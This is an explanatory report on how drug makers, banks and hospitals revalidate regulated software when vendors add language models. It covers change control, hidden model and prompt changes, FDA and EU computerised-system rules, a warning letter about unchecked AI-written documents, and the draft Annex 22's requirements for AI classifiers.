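# Revalidating Regulated Software After a Vendor Adds a Language Model

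## What validation means and what a language model changes

Validation is documented evidence that software does what its user needs. Drug makers, banks and hospitals must gather this evidence before relying on certain software, and must keep it current for as long as they use the software. The practice developed around programs that give the same output for the same input. Vendors now add language models to such programs in routine updates, so a tool that a company validated years ago may start to draft text or suggest decisions. The company then has to work out whether its old evidence still holds and, if not, what new evidence it can get.

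Validation starts from the intended use, a written statement of what the tool is for, in which process, and who relies on its output. One program can have several intended uses. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of medical devices, uses a spreadsheet as an example. A factory that only records time and temperature readings in the spreadsheet may need to do little more than assess the supplier and install the program properly. If the factory then adds a formula to monitor whether the process is performing well, the formula may need its own validation. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers consider intended use feature by feature.

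The FDA's older definition, in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), also guidance for the device industry, calls for "objective evidence that software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". It adds that the software must be able to meet its requirements "consistently". In practice, someone writes down the requirements, derives test cases from them, states the expected result of each test in advance, runs the tests and records the results. Firms adopted a paper-heavy version of this process early on, often with a screenshot for each step. According to Novak, Kellner and colleagues in *The Next AI Revolution* (2025), that practice has hardly changed in decades.

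A tool that has passed validation is in a validated state only while its owner keeps it under control. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which covers computerised systems in the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), drug makers should periodically re-evaluate each system, including its upgrade history.

### An ordinary update

A drug plant might record its deviations in a quality tool that runs on the vendor's servers and that staff use through a browser. A deviation is a departure from procedure, such as a cold room that got too warm or a skipped cleaning step. One of the plant's written requirements is that the tool sets an investigation's due date thirty days after someone opens the record. The test is easy to write. A tester opens a record on 1 March and checks that the due date is 31 March.

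Now the vendor releases a version that handles time zones differently. The plant deals with this through change control. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the GMP guideline on validation, defines change control as a formal system in which qualified people from the relevant disciplines review "proposed or actual changes" that might affect the validated status. They assess a change's possible effects and check the supporting data before approving it, and where appropriate they check afterwards that it worked. The words "or actual" suit hosted software, because the plant did not propose this change and may be unable to refuse it.

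The quality staff read the vendor's release notes and see that time stamps feed two functions the plant relies on, the due date and the electronic signature. They rerun the tests for both, compare the results with last year's, and sign. Testers call this regression testing. Revalidation means repeating all or part of a validation because something has changed, and here it takes a handful of tests and a short record. The FDA describes much the same routine in its 2026 guidance for a hosted tool that updates automatically. The vendor supplies a summary of the changes and its own test results, and the manufacturer judges the effect on its intended use, tests in proportion to the risk, and keeps a record. A change to the help menu would probably need no testing.

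When the FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it traced 242 to software failures. In 192 of those, almost four in five, the defect was introduced by a change made after the product first went on the market. The figures are old and cover only failures serious enough for a recall, but they support the agency's rule that after any change, even a small one, the owner has to re-establish the software's validation status, looking at the whole system as well as the part that changed.

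### Who has to validate what

A drug manufacturer is responsible for every computerised system it uses in work covered by good manufacturing practice (GMP). GMP is one of the "good practice" rule sets for making, testing and studying medicines, known together as GxP. The European Commission's 2011 annex, a guideline for interpreting EU directives, leaves the extent of validation to the manufacturer's documented risk assessment.

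Banks validate models, such as the formula that scores a loan applicant, more than they validate software itself. Staff other than the model's developers test it, challenge its assumptions and monitor its results, a practice bankers call model risk management. US supervisors' guidance on this practice has covered models bought from vendors since 2011, but their 2026 guidance excludes generative AI.

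If clinical software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must first validate it under US regulation, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. Many clinical tools fall outside device law. The hospital is responsible for finding out whether a tool works on its own patients and records. Some vendors help with this local testing. Novak and colleagues mention an open-source suite from Epic, which sells electronic health records, for testing AI models at the hospital that uses them.

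When a vendor hosts the tool, the vendor does more of the work, but responsibility stays with the user organisation, meaning the drug maker, bank or hospital that uses the tool and answers to the regulator for that use. The FDA held in 2002 that a device manufacturer keeps ultimate responsibility regardless of its contracts or how it divides the tasks. In 2025, European regulators and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a grouping of medicines inspectorates, proposed equally firm wording in a consultation draft revising PIC/S's *Annex 11*. Under the draft, which is not in force, a drug maker "remains fully responsible" for outsourced activities. It may use the vendor's validation documents, but it must review whether they cover the version it runs and the process it runs it in.

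The customer has the duty to validate, even though it did not write the software and cannot change it, because only the customer knows the intended use. The vendor can show that the due-date field adds thirty days correctly, but does not know whether thirty days is right for this plant. The FDA also pointed out in 2002 that a company that develops off-the-shelf software may not be directly answerable under the agency's regulations. If the duty moved to the vendor along with the servers, an inspector might have nobody to hold responsible.

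### What a language model is, as far as validation is concerned

A language model is a program that continues a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed until it makes a new version. A user or another program sends the model a text called the prompt. The model uses the prompt and its weights to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

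The software usually picks each word partly at random, giving more likely words a better chance, which is called sampling. One run might open a summary with "The cold room exceeded" and the next with "Temperature in the cold room". Each later word depends on the words before it, so the two summaries can become increasingly different. Sampling is the simplest cause of such variation, though there are others.

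In a business tool, the prompt has two parts. The first is a set of standing instructions, which normally comes from the vendor. For example, Veeva sells drug makers software that includes a set of AI agents called *Vault AI*. Each agent has a configured objective, some context, and instructions that define the model's role and limits. Rewriting one sentence of those instructions can change the output even though the model's weights stay the same.

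The second part is whatever the user's record contains, and it is open-ended. A tester can check a date field with the last day of February, an impossible date and an empty entry, and be fairly confident about the rest. But an operator writes a deviation description as free text, which may include local abbreviations and leave out details, so no short list of test cases can cover it.

Adding a language model also involves more companies. The model developer trains the model, the vendor builds it into the tool, and the user organisation relies on its output. Veeva's standard agents use models from Anthropic and Amazon that run on Amazon's Bedrock service, and Veeva upgrades the agents in its regular product releases, three times a year. A customer can also connect its own model provider to Veeva's platform, which then sends the customer's data to that provider. The customer is then also responsible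 for choosing the model.

### The release that adds a model

At the drug plant, the vendor's next routine release adds a language model to the deviation form. When an operator saves a description, the tool shows a draft summary and proposes a class, "critical" or "not critical". Before the release, a member of the quality staff read the description and chose the class unaided.

The class determines how a deviation is handled. At this plant, a critical deviation holds the affected batch until the investigation is over, while a non-critical one joins a queue. Wrongly classing a deviation as critical therefore wastes some time, but wrongly classing one as non-critical could let a bad batch through. Errors in the summary can be harder to notice. For example, a summary could correctly state that the cold room was too warm but mislead the next reader by leaving out that this lasted six hours.

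The plant's statement of intended use covers recording, routing and storing deviations, but not judging how serious they are, because the tool did not previously do that. So the old tests may all still pass, with the due date still falling on 31 March, but those results are not evidence about the new function.

How much evidence the function needs depends on who relies on it. The FDA's 2026 guidance gives a similar example, a device maker's system for handling products that fail their specification. Opening a record in that system is not high risk, because the factory has separate procedures for setting the bad product aside. A function that prompts staff to decide whether products already sold need correcting or removing is high risk, because a failure could leave unsafe devices in use. The manufacturer in the example writes detailed test scripts for that function and repeats tests in various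 scenarios. The plant's new classifier is only a convenience if quality staff still read every description and choose the class themselves. It could become high risk if they get used to clicking "accept", because the classifier would then be making the decision.

### Two assumptions under strain

Conventional software testing assumes that a test passed once will pass again. Regression testing depends on this assumption, because the tester reruns an old test after a change and treats a different result as a sign that the change broke something. When the tool samples its text, a different summary may not indicate a fault, and a correct "not critical" today is weaker evidence that the tool will answer correctly tomorrow. The 2025 PIC/S draft calls for test scripts detailed enough for staff to repeat the steps correctly, but the plant can repeat them exactly and still get a different answer from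 the model.

Drug makers already validate processes whose output varies, since nobody expects two batches of tablets to be identical. Under the European Commission's 2015 guideline, a plant validating a process in the traditional way makes several batches under routine conditions, with three in a row as the generally accepted minimum, and takes enough samples to establish the normal range of variation. In 2002 the FDA described statistical testing for software, which uses large numbers of randomly generated inputs that mirror real use, but noted that it needs a stable product. A language model makes it harder to rely on one test with one expected result. Whether it makes validation itself equally hard depends on whether the plant can use a minimum success rate instead.

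Testers have also assumed that they, or someone they can ask, can learn how the component works. The FDA's 2002 advice on changes depends on this assumption: to decide which tests to rerun, the analyst goes through specifications and source code to see what else the change might affect. Buyers of commercial software never had full access to this information. The same guidance acknowledged that vendors often withhold their documents and recommended testing the software from the outside in such cases, but warned that this is not enough for many applications. (The 2026 guidance has since replaced that passage and suggests evidence about the vendor instead, such as certifications and a review of its development practices.) Still, someone at the vendor could always open the code and find the rule that set the due date. There may be no such person for the classifier, because the vendor did not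 train the model, and the model's developer has the weights but cannot read the reason for a "not critical" from them as a programmer reads a rule in code.

In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug maker that had built its own AI tool to classify deviations. Quality staff approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. The company noticed only after comparing several months of results by site that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and this site did packaging. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the error is plausible. The company could find the cause because it had built the tool and knew which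 site's data had gone into it. A plant that received its classifier in a vendor's release could notice the same pattern, but it would have to ask the vendor for an explanation, and the vendor would have to ask the model developer.

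## How the model arrives and how the change is noticed

The drug plant received its classifier in a routine release, and the feature was already working when staff next logged in. Vendors also add language models in other ways. How a model arrives largely determines whether a user organisation can refuse it or test it first, and sometimes whether the organisation knows about it at all.

### Forms of arrival

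A new feature is easiest to handle when it stays off until someone turns it on. Veeva made its Vault AI agents generally available in August 2026. A customer must first sign a zero-dollar order form (Veeva, 2026). An administrator then enables Vault AI, activates the agents and gives staff permission to use them, according to the Veeva (2026) release notes. Quality staff can step in at any of these points.

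Fenergo, which sells software that banks use to take on and check clients, offers a similar choice. Its release note *Digital Agents Now Available* (30 September 2025) introduced agents that extract data from client documents and resolve screening hits, which are possible matches between a client and a name on a sanctions or watch list. The bank enables each agent and sets whether it works manually, semi-autonomously or fully autonomously. Hospitals also choose which AI tools to activate in the records software they buy from Epic. Penn State Health signed up for the full set and was still weighing which tools to use from its first day, according to Becker's *Health systems begin activating Epic's new features*.

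Some vendors turn a new feature on for every customer. *New athenaOne features arrive in Spring 2026 release* (athenahealth, 2026), dated 26 May, describes updates to athenaOne, a records and billing system that more than 170,000 clinicians use. An AI function sets the copay, the share of the bill a patient owes at the visit. Another function moves advertisements and spam faxes out of the queues that staff work through. "Every practice in the network receives every update, automatically," athenahealth wrote. The company promised notice and training material before updates go live, but did not mention a way to turn either function off. It also did not say whether a language model or some other kind of AI sets the copay, and a practice would have to ask before planning any test.

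An optional feature can also become a default. In August 2026, Veeva automatically turned on a new document viewer for customers who had enabled its AI. The viewer offers a one-click AI summary of the differences between two versions of a document, a function those customers may not have considered when they enabled AI. In September 2026, Veeva ticked a settings box in every customer's drug safety system to give them all a panel for highlighting incoming documents. That panel may not involve AI, but the change shows that a vendor can turn on a setting that a customer has left off.

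A vendor can also replace the engine behind an existing function. In release 26B of its accounts-payable software, Oracle made a generative AI component called Document IO the default engine for reading invoices, in place of its older Intelligent Document Recognition. In a forum post, *26B Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control Questions*, a customer asked whether the switch would happen even with the related AI feature turned off. The customer thought that would make no sense, but quoted release notes that referred to "all customers". Invoices are rarely a GxP matter, but a similar change to a tool that reads suppliers' test certificates would be, and users might see no difference on the screen.

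The change is even harder to notice when a feature already uses a language model and the vendor replaces that model. Veeva runs its standard agents on a model listed in the settings as "Vault AI Basic", and customers cannot choose another. The name does not identify a model version, so the settings page could look the same after Veeva replaced the model. Customers can pick an exact model only for agents they build themselves.

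Veeva's *Vault AI Releases* (2026) logs the changes the company makes between its main releases, which may include "model updates, or minor adjustments". It lists five releases from 28 August to 30 October 2026. None of the entries names a new model, but the release of 11 September made substantial changes behind the same chat window. The agent that answers questions about a record began to read up to 250 related records instead of 25. Simple database questions went to a faster tool, and only new or complex ones went to the more capable agent. Veeva applies the changes to all customers on the general release, so in practice a customer there who does not want the record agent's new behaviour can only deactivate the agent.

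Finally, an assistant may work across all of an organisation's records. Epic told the trade publication Becker's, for its article *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, that its assistant, Art, would answer clinicians' questions from a patient's notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. In February 2026, Epic also released a feature that listens to the visit, drafts the note and, in Epic's words, "queues up orders based on the conversation". A hospital cannot easily list everything such an assistant does, because it takes the whole chart as input and does whatever the clinician asks. Veeva gives each agent its own user account, which can only read data by default. Administrators can change the account's rights, and customers who extend the agents with the software kit described in Veeva's *Developer Features in 26R1* can let the agents create, modify or remove data.

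### Layers that can change without a visible release

Different companies may maintain different parts of a language model feature. A change to any part can alter the output while the tool's version number stays the same.

| Layer | What it is | What a change could do at the plant | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Shift the border between "critical" and "not critical" | Model developer |
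| Version alias | A general name that points to whichever model version is current | Send descriptions to a different model under the same name | Model developer, cloud host or vendor |
| System prompt | The standing instructions sent with every request | Make summaries shorter, so that they leave out how long a fault lasted | Vendor |
| Retrieval index | A searchable store from which the tool adds passages to the prompt | Put a different past deviation or procedure in front of the model | Vendor builds it, the plant's records fill it |
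| Filters | Checks that block or alter requests and answers | Return no summary for a description that mentions blood | Cloud host, model developer or vendor |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on the host's chips | Change a borderline answer through small differences in rounding | Cloud host or model developer |
| Tool permissions | The list of actions the model may trigger | Let an agent that could only read a record also edit it | Vendor and the plant's administrators |

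The vendor often controls only the system prompt, the design of the index and some of the permissions. It may be able to request a particular model version, but model developers retire old versions, and the vendor then has to switch on the developer's schedule. Craig Bradley, in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, a trade article written partly with AI, warns that new hardware or a new program for running the model can change its numerical precision even if nobody touches the model. He adds that laboratories often miss these changes because the IT department handles them. With a hosted tool, the changes may be made by staff at a cloud company that has no contract with the laboratory.

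A user organisation that supplies its own model still controls only some of these layers. Veeva recommends that such customers turn on their cloud provider's content filter, which the provider can then revise. Vendors also buy in components from other companies. Oracle (2026) announced in April that it had secured rights to Lucinity's AI agent technology for its financial crime software. A bank using that software may therefore depend on design decisions by a company it never assessed.

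The user organisation can change the output without meaning to. If the plant's tool looks up similar past deviations before it proposes a class, every deviation that staff close may be used as input for later proposals. Several wrongly classed records could then make further errors more likely, even if the vendor changes nothing.

### How the user organisation finds out

Customers learn of changes mainly through release notes, which work best for big scheduled releases. Veeva's *About the 25R3 Release* (2025) lists the validation package for 3 November and the first production update for 21 November, which left customers 18 days to prepare. According to Veeva's *About Vault Releases*, customers can also sign up for emails that begin four weeks before a general release. For the more frequent AI releases, however, Veeva publishes its notes on the day of deployment, so even a plant that reads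 them promptly learns of a change when it is already live.

Veeva holds any change with "significant GxP validation impact" for the next general release. This is a useful safeguard, but Veeva has to judge significance without knowing what each customer uses an agent for. Suppose staff at the plant ask the record agent whether a cold room has failed the same way before, and the room has 90 related records. Until 11 September 2026, the agent could read at most 25 of them. It can now read them all, and its answers are probably better. But the plant's earlier tests covered the old answers, and an investigator who relied on one of those answers might want to know that it was incomplete.

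The number of updates is another problem. Fenergo's *Product Updates* page lists 476 entries, and the AI agents appear between improvements to a client portal's appearance and a change to data deletion. Someone at the bank has to read all the entries, know which functions the bank uses, and recognise that "automates screening hit resolution" affects a compliance decision. The Oracle customer read the notes closely and still had to ask what they meant.

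Notices required by contract should work better because the vendor is obliged to send them. Bradley recommends contracts that require notice before any model update, with documents explaining what changed. He also advises laboratories to check from time to time that the vendor gives this notice. Such a clause fails if the cloud host doesn't tell the vendor about an update. It can also fail because a vendor may not count a rewritten system prompt as a "model update".

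Many vendors publish a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for them. A model developer newly added to the list is a good sign that a language model is coming. The list is a poor guide to later changes, because a new model from the same developer adds no name. A vendor that already stores its data with Amazon might also add no name when it starts using a model on Amazon's Bedrock service. If a vendor licenses technology and runs it on its own servers, the company that made the technology may never handle customer data and so never appear on the list.

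User organisations also keep inventories of their systems, and increasingly of the AI in them, but these go out of date unless someone updates them. Names are a particular problem, because vendors change them and also add functions under the same name. In Veeva's *What's New in Vault CRM 26R1.2*, the "Free Text Agent" became the "Text Monitoring Agent", so a search for the old name could miss it. Oracle (2026) announced on 2 February that its Clinical AI Agent, which already drafted visit notes, could now draft orders for tests and prescriptions. On 19 August Oracle (2026) added fee coding and review of the patient's chart. If a hospital had listed the product as "drafts visit notes" and never updated the entry, its inventory would omit these new functions.

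The remaining way to learn of the change is from staff. An operator who sees a new box on the deviation form may well ask about it, and this could be the plant's first warning. But staff can report only the changes they can see. Nobody at a medical practice will notice that the software has mistaken a referral for a spam fax unless the sender calls, and a copay produced by a new engine looks like any other copay.

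The tool's audit trail, which records who did what, can fill part of the gap. When an agent runs unattended, Veeva logs the action under the agent's own user name. When a person starts the action, Veeva logs the agent as acting "on behalf of" that person. A monthly search for agent names would let the plant see which agents its staff use, including any it never approved. The search would probably miss a summary that an operator copied by hand, since the text would enter the record under the operator's name.

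### Assessing the impact

Suppose the plant's quality staff first learn of the classifier from an operator on the morning of the release. They open a change control record, although the change has already happened, and ask the vendor which model the feature uses, what text the model receives and who can change it. A full answer may take weeks, but most of the assessment does not depend on it.

They begin by tracing where the output goes. The summary becomes part of the deviation record when the operator saves the form, and the investigator, the person who releases the batch and perhaps an inspector will read it later. The class determines whether the plant holds the batch. It also feeds a quarterly trend report that counts critical deviations by production line, so a wrong class can mislead people who never open the record. The vendor calls the class a "suggestion", but that label reveals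 little about its effect on regulated records. Bradley suggests asking whether the function creates, modifies or directly influences a record that regulations require. Here the summary creates part of such a record, and the class directly influences one.

The staff then compare the new function with the plant's statement of intended use, and both outputs fall outside it. The comparison is harder when a function expands gradually. Nasdaq Verafin sells banks software that raises alerts about possible money laundering. In 2025 it added an assistant to help investigators research people and companies. By June 2026 it was planning agents that close false alerts on their own, with each institution setting the level of automation and human review, according to TradeInformer's *Nasdaq Verafin adds AML and fraud agents, plans third-party deployment model*. A bank that approved the research assistant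 has no evidence about how well the agents close alerts, and nobody investigates an alert that is closed by mistake.

Sometimes the intended use stays the same and only the means change, as with Oracle's invoice engine. The user organisation can then reuse the old requirements and expected results, but it has to run the tests again because the earlier results came from a different component.

Next, the staff find out whether they can isolate the feature. Vendors of shared cloud software cannot hold back an update for one client, as consultant Kevin Shea notes in *Bridging the Gap*, so a client can separate itself from a change only through its settings. But a setting may only hide a feature, which is why Veeva's *New in 26R2* (2026) labels some features "Auto-on" even though administrators have a checkbox. A hidden classifier might still run, send descriptions to the model developer and store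 a class that later appears in a report. The plant should submit a test deviation with the feature off and check the record and the log for any output. It should repeat the check after the next release, in case the vendor has reset the checkbox.

The plant also needs somewhere to test the feature away from live records, which the vendor may not provide. Customers normally preview a Veeva release in a separate environment, but according to Veeva's notes for August 2026, the preview environments did not have the option to enable Vault AI.

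After the assessment, the plant can disable the function, restrict it to certain people, sites or tasks, validate it before use, or accept it and record why. It should decide separately for each output, because the summary and the class carry different risks.

The plant turns off the proposed classification because it has no test results on how often the tool wrongly proposes "not critical". If the vendor offers no switch, staff can classify from a view that shows only the operator's original description, and look at the proposed class afterwards, if at all. This safeguard is weaker than a switch because it depends on everyone following the procedure, even on a busy day.

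A plant can start by restricting where it uses the summary. For example, it might use it only for deviations that staff have already classed as not critical, keep the original description beside it and have the investigator read both. Memorial Hermann, a Texas hospital system, took a similar approach with an Epic feature that drafts notes to patients about their test results. It tried the feature in one clinic in December 2025 and had expanded it across the system by September 2026 (Memorial Hermann, 2026). Fenergo similarly advises banks to begin in semi-autonomous mode, measure the effect and raise the agents' autonomy gradually. A restriction gives the plant time and local experience, but the plant still has to validate the summary for the use it allows. If it later wants the model to class deviations as well, it must first rewrite the intended use and set acceptance criteria.

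Accepting a change with a record is suitable when the change affects no regulated record or decision, as with a chatbot that searches the vendor's help pages. Bradley argues that even then the plant should write down what changed, why it judged the impact low and who made the judgement, since an inspector may treat a missing record as a fault in itself. The sector's rules determine how large a change must be before it needs more than a record.

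Whatever the plant decides, its quality staff have to list every deviation opened in the hours or weeks between the vendor switching the feature on and the decision. Someone who has not seen the proposed class then reclassifies each deviation from its original description, starting with those marked "not critical" whose batches the plant has not yet shipped. Where the two classifications differ, the plant opens an investigation into the batch and keeps both classifications as its first evidence of how the classifier performs on the plant's own records.

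## Drug manufacturing: computerised-system rules and the draft annex on AI

No rule in force for drug manufacturing mentions language models, so the plant that switched off its classifier and limited its summaries has to work out its duties from older texts about computers and records. A European draft from July 2025 covers language models and would keep them out of the decisions that most affect patients. Industry objected strongly, and the regulators are reconsidering.

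### The rules in force

Two legally binding US regulations apply to software in a drug plant. Section 211.68 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR) is part of the FDA's manufacturing rules for medicines, and Part 11 of the same title governs electronic records and signatures. Plants that supply the EU also follow the 2011 text of Annex 11, which is formally a guideline, but inspectors hold plants to it. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the international association of research-based drug companies, treats the EU annexes as regulation.

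| Text | Validation | Changes | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.68 (US law) | The plant checks its computers under "a written program designed to assure proper performance" | "Only" "authorized personnel" may change master production records | No specific rule |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US law) | "Validation of systems to ensure accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" | "Revision and change control procedures" for system documentation | People who "develop, maintain, or use" a system need suitable training |
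| EU Annex 11 (2011 guideline) | "The application should be validated" | Only "in a controlled manner in accordance with a defined procedure" | A formal agreement with each supplier; the need for an audit depends on risk |

Section 211.68 also requires a plant to check a computer's inputs and outputs for accuracy. The amount and frequency of checking depend on "the complexity and reliability of the computer or related system". The plant has no figures for the classifier's reliability on the day of the release, so the cautious reading is that someone checks every output until the plant has them.

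A tool that words its summary differently each time may still meet Part 11's validation requirement of "consistent intended performance", depending largely on how the plant defines that performance. If a summary must state what failed, for how long and which batches were exposed, two summaries in different words can both pass. In its 2003 guidance on the scope of Part 11, the FDA also said it would use discretion in enforcing the validation requirement, though firms still had to meet the manufacturing rules. It advised firms to match validation to documented risk. Its example of software that hardly needed validating was a word processor used only to write procedures, but word processors now come with language models that can write the procedures themselves.

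The 2011 Annex 11 already states that when a system replaces a manual operation, there should be "no resultant decrease in product quality ...". If the tool takes over classification from the quality staff, an inspector could ask how the plant knows that the tool's classifications are no worse than theirs. To answer, the plant would need to know how often its staff classified correctly.

The revision of Annex 11, which regulators put out for consultation in 2025 and have not finished, is firmer about suppliers. It has grown from four and a half pages to 19, according to McGhee's (2026) *Innovation and Regulation*, a summary of a talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish medicines inspector whose team is working on it. Regulators would treat a cloud service the same as a system on the plant's own servers, and the plant would have to audit its service providers.

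Alstrup described a case in which inspectors at a large drug company found that nobody had validated a critical system used in clinical trials, because the company had accepted its cloud vendor's assurances. The vendor then refused to deal with the auditors, and the product's approval was delayed by four months. The summary is unofficial and does not identify the companies. The plant with the new classifier is in a weaker position than that drug company, since such a plant usually has no contract with the model developer.

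### Guidance that fills the gap

To turn these rules into working procedures, drug makers mostly use GAMP 5, a non-binding guide from an industry body, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). The second edition, from 2022, sorts software into infrastructure, standard products used as supplied, products that customers configure, and custom code. Validation effort generally rises in that order, adjusted for risk, and a customer that has assessed its vendor can rely on some of the vendor's testing.

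The plant's deviation tool is a configured product. The classifier fits the scheme badly because the plant configured nothing, yet the output depends on what its operators write. ISPE published a separate GAMP guide to AI in July 2025. It keeps the usual life cycle of concept, project, operation and retirement, and adds work on data and models, such as evaluating a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. The plant can use the guide to plan its work, but not to obtain records that the vendor or the model developer withholds. The need is growing because generative models are moving quickly from experiments into GxP work, as Henrichmann and Stockton reported from a 2026 ISPE meeting in *Highlights from the Validation and GAMP® Track*.

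The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance applies only to manufacturers of medical devices, and only to the software they use in production or in their quality management system. The agency issued the final text in September 2025 and an updated version in 2026. The guidance does not cover software that is itself a medical device or part of one, or a drug maker's quality tool under the drug rules. A company that sells its medicine in an autoinjector, which is part drug and part device, might be covered for the device side of its work. Other drug makers can use the guidance's approach of matching the amount of testing to the harm a failure could do, but they cannot cite it as the FDA's position on section 211.68.

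In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that under this draft a company assesses in seven steps whether a model is credible for one defined context of use, rather than validating the model. The risk depends on how much the model's output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. At the plant, a wrong class has serious consequences either way. The classifier's influence is large if staff accept what it proposes and small if they decide before they see it.

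### A warning letter about AI

The FDA has already enforced the existing rules against a firm that used AI. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is an FDA warning letter of 2 April to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, where inspectors had found insects and filth the previous October. The firm told the inspectors that it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The agency did not object to the use of AI itself. It cited the firm because nobody had checked the documents, a breach of 21 CFR 211.22(c), under which a firm's quality unit approves or rejects its procedures and specifications.

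Inspectors also found that the firm had shipped drugs without validating its manufacturing process. The firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it. If the firm resumes production, the FDA expects an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces for use in manufacturing.

This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (NutraIngredients, 2026). An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not read it as hostile to AI. The case is extreme, and a well-run plant can learn little about validation from it. Purolea chose its AI tools itself, and the FDA cited neither section 211.68 nor Part 11. The point about review still applies.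 Under 21 CFR 211.22(a), the quality unit must make sure that the firm has fully investigated any production errors, and a deviation summary that omits six hours of warm storage could mislead that investigation. The quality unit would be responsible for the omission whether a person or an AI tool wrote the summary.

### What draft Annex 22 would require

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* is the European text that deals with AI directly. The European Commission and PIC/S put it out for comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The six-page text would supplement Annex 11. It would also affect plants outside Europe, because they must meet EU standards to export to the EU. According to Drapeau, the FDA and the British medicines regulator observed the drafting.

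The draft annex covers models that learned from data and are used in critical applications, meaning those with a "direct impact" on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, plants should use only models that are static, meaning they stop changing once training ends, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The draft also excludes generative AI and language models by name, so a language model would still be excluded even if it were frozen and always chose the likeliest word. The draft does not mention agents, but an agent built on a language model is generative and would fall under the same exclusion.

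A plant could still use a language model in non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff would always have to be responsible for making sure that its output suits the intended use. For such uses, the plant "may" consider the rest of the annex but would not have to follow it.

The remaining clauses therefore cover other kinds of model, such as an image classifier that rejects cracked vials. They still matter to the plant because they show what evidence these regulators expect for an automated classification, and because any later permission for language models would probably be based on them.

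**Intended use and acceptance criteria.** Before testing begins, process experts describe the task, the kinds of input the model will receive, including rare ones, and the known limitations. They also set the acceptance criteria. Plants may need separate criteria for subgroups, such as sites or types of defect. Under clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", the criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. This requires plants to measure what the 2011 Annex 11 states only as a general principle.

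Suppose a panel of experts re-examines 400 of the plant's old deviations and finds that 40 were critical. The staff had caught 36 of those and had wrongly marked 18 of the other 360 as critical, so they were right in 378 cases, or 94.5%. The classifier catches only 30 of the 40 but wrongly marks just 2 of the rest. It is right in 388 cases, or 97%, and looks better than the staff while missing ten critical deviations to their four. The draft's suggested measures include sensitivity, which here is the share of critical deviations that the tool catches. On sensitivity the staff score 90% and the tool 75%, so it fails. (How many cases a plant needs before such figures mean much is a separate problem.)

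Drapeau doubts that most organisations have ever measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate. In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) accepted the principle of comparing AI with the process it replaces, but warned that AI may change the process too much for a direct comparison.

**Test data.** The test cases must cover all common and rare variations, and the correct answers need "a very high degree of correctness", which a plant can achieve, for example, by having several experts label them independently. The draft discourages using generative AI to produce test cases or labels. The test data must not have been used to develop or train the model. Drapeau considers this impossible to prove for a language model trained on a vast collection of text that the plant cannot inspect. The objection is sound for published examples and old documents, but weaker for the plant's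 own records. The draft allows a plant to collect test data after training has ended, and a deviation that an operator wrote up last week cannot have been in the training data of a model released last year. The plant would need to know the model's training date and start again with fresh records whenever the vendor changed the model. It would also have to keep the test records out of the store of past deviations that the tool searches, or the tool might look up the answer.

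**Explainability.** For critical uses, the system should record which features of each case contributed to the result, and a reviewer should check that those features make sense. The draft names two techniques, SHAP and LIME, that estimate how much each part of an input affected the output. This check might have exposed the fault in the home-made deviation classifier described in Pharmaceutical Online, which looked for words such as "sterile" and scored a deviation low or medium when it did not find them. Drapeau objects to asking a language model for its reasons instead, because the answer is only more generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached its result.

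**Confidence.** The system should log a confidence score for each classification where applicable, and the plant should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and a fluent false sentence can have a high probability. Confidence is easier to test for a choice between two classes than for a summary, because a tester can check whether the tool is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. The plant could run this check only if the vendor shows it the score.

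**Change and monitoring.** The plant puts the model under change control before use, considers retesting after any change to the model, the system or the process, and fully justifies any decision not to retest. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes and monitor the inputs for drift. Even when a supplier trained the model, the plant must have access to documentation on it and review that documentation. These clauses rely on the plant seeing changes as they happen. If a cloud company can replace the model without changing its name, the plant may not know that it needs to consider retesting.

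**Human review.** If a model only gives input to a person's decision, the plant may test the model less. It must then write that person's responsibility into the intended use, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. It keeps records of the review, and in some cases someone may have to check every output. The Pharmaceutical Online article describes this as the harder part, because most teams know far more about testing software than about showing that a reviewer is consistent.

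### Whether the classifier is critical

If the tool's proposed class takes effect as soon as the operator saves the form, a wrong "not critical" can lead to the release of a bad batch without further review. That is a critical use on any reading of the draft, so the plant could not use a language model for it. The plant would leave the function off or ask the vendor for a different kind of classifier, trained on labelled deviations and then frozen, that always gives the same class for the same description. If it chose the classifier, the plant would have to test it on its own records against the clauses above.

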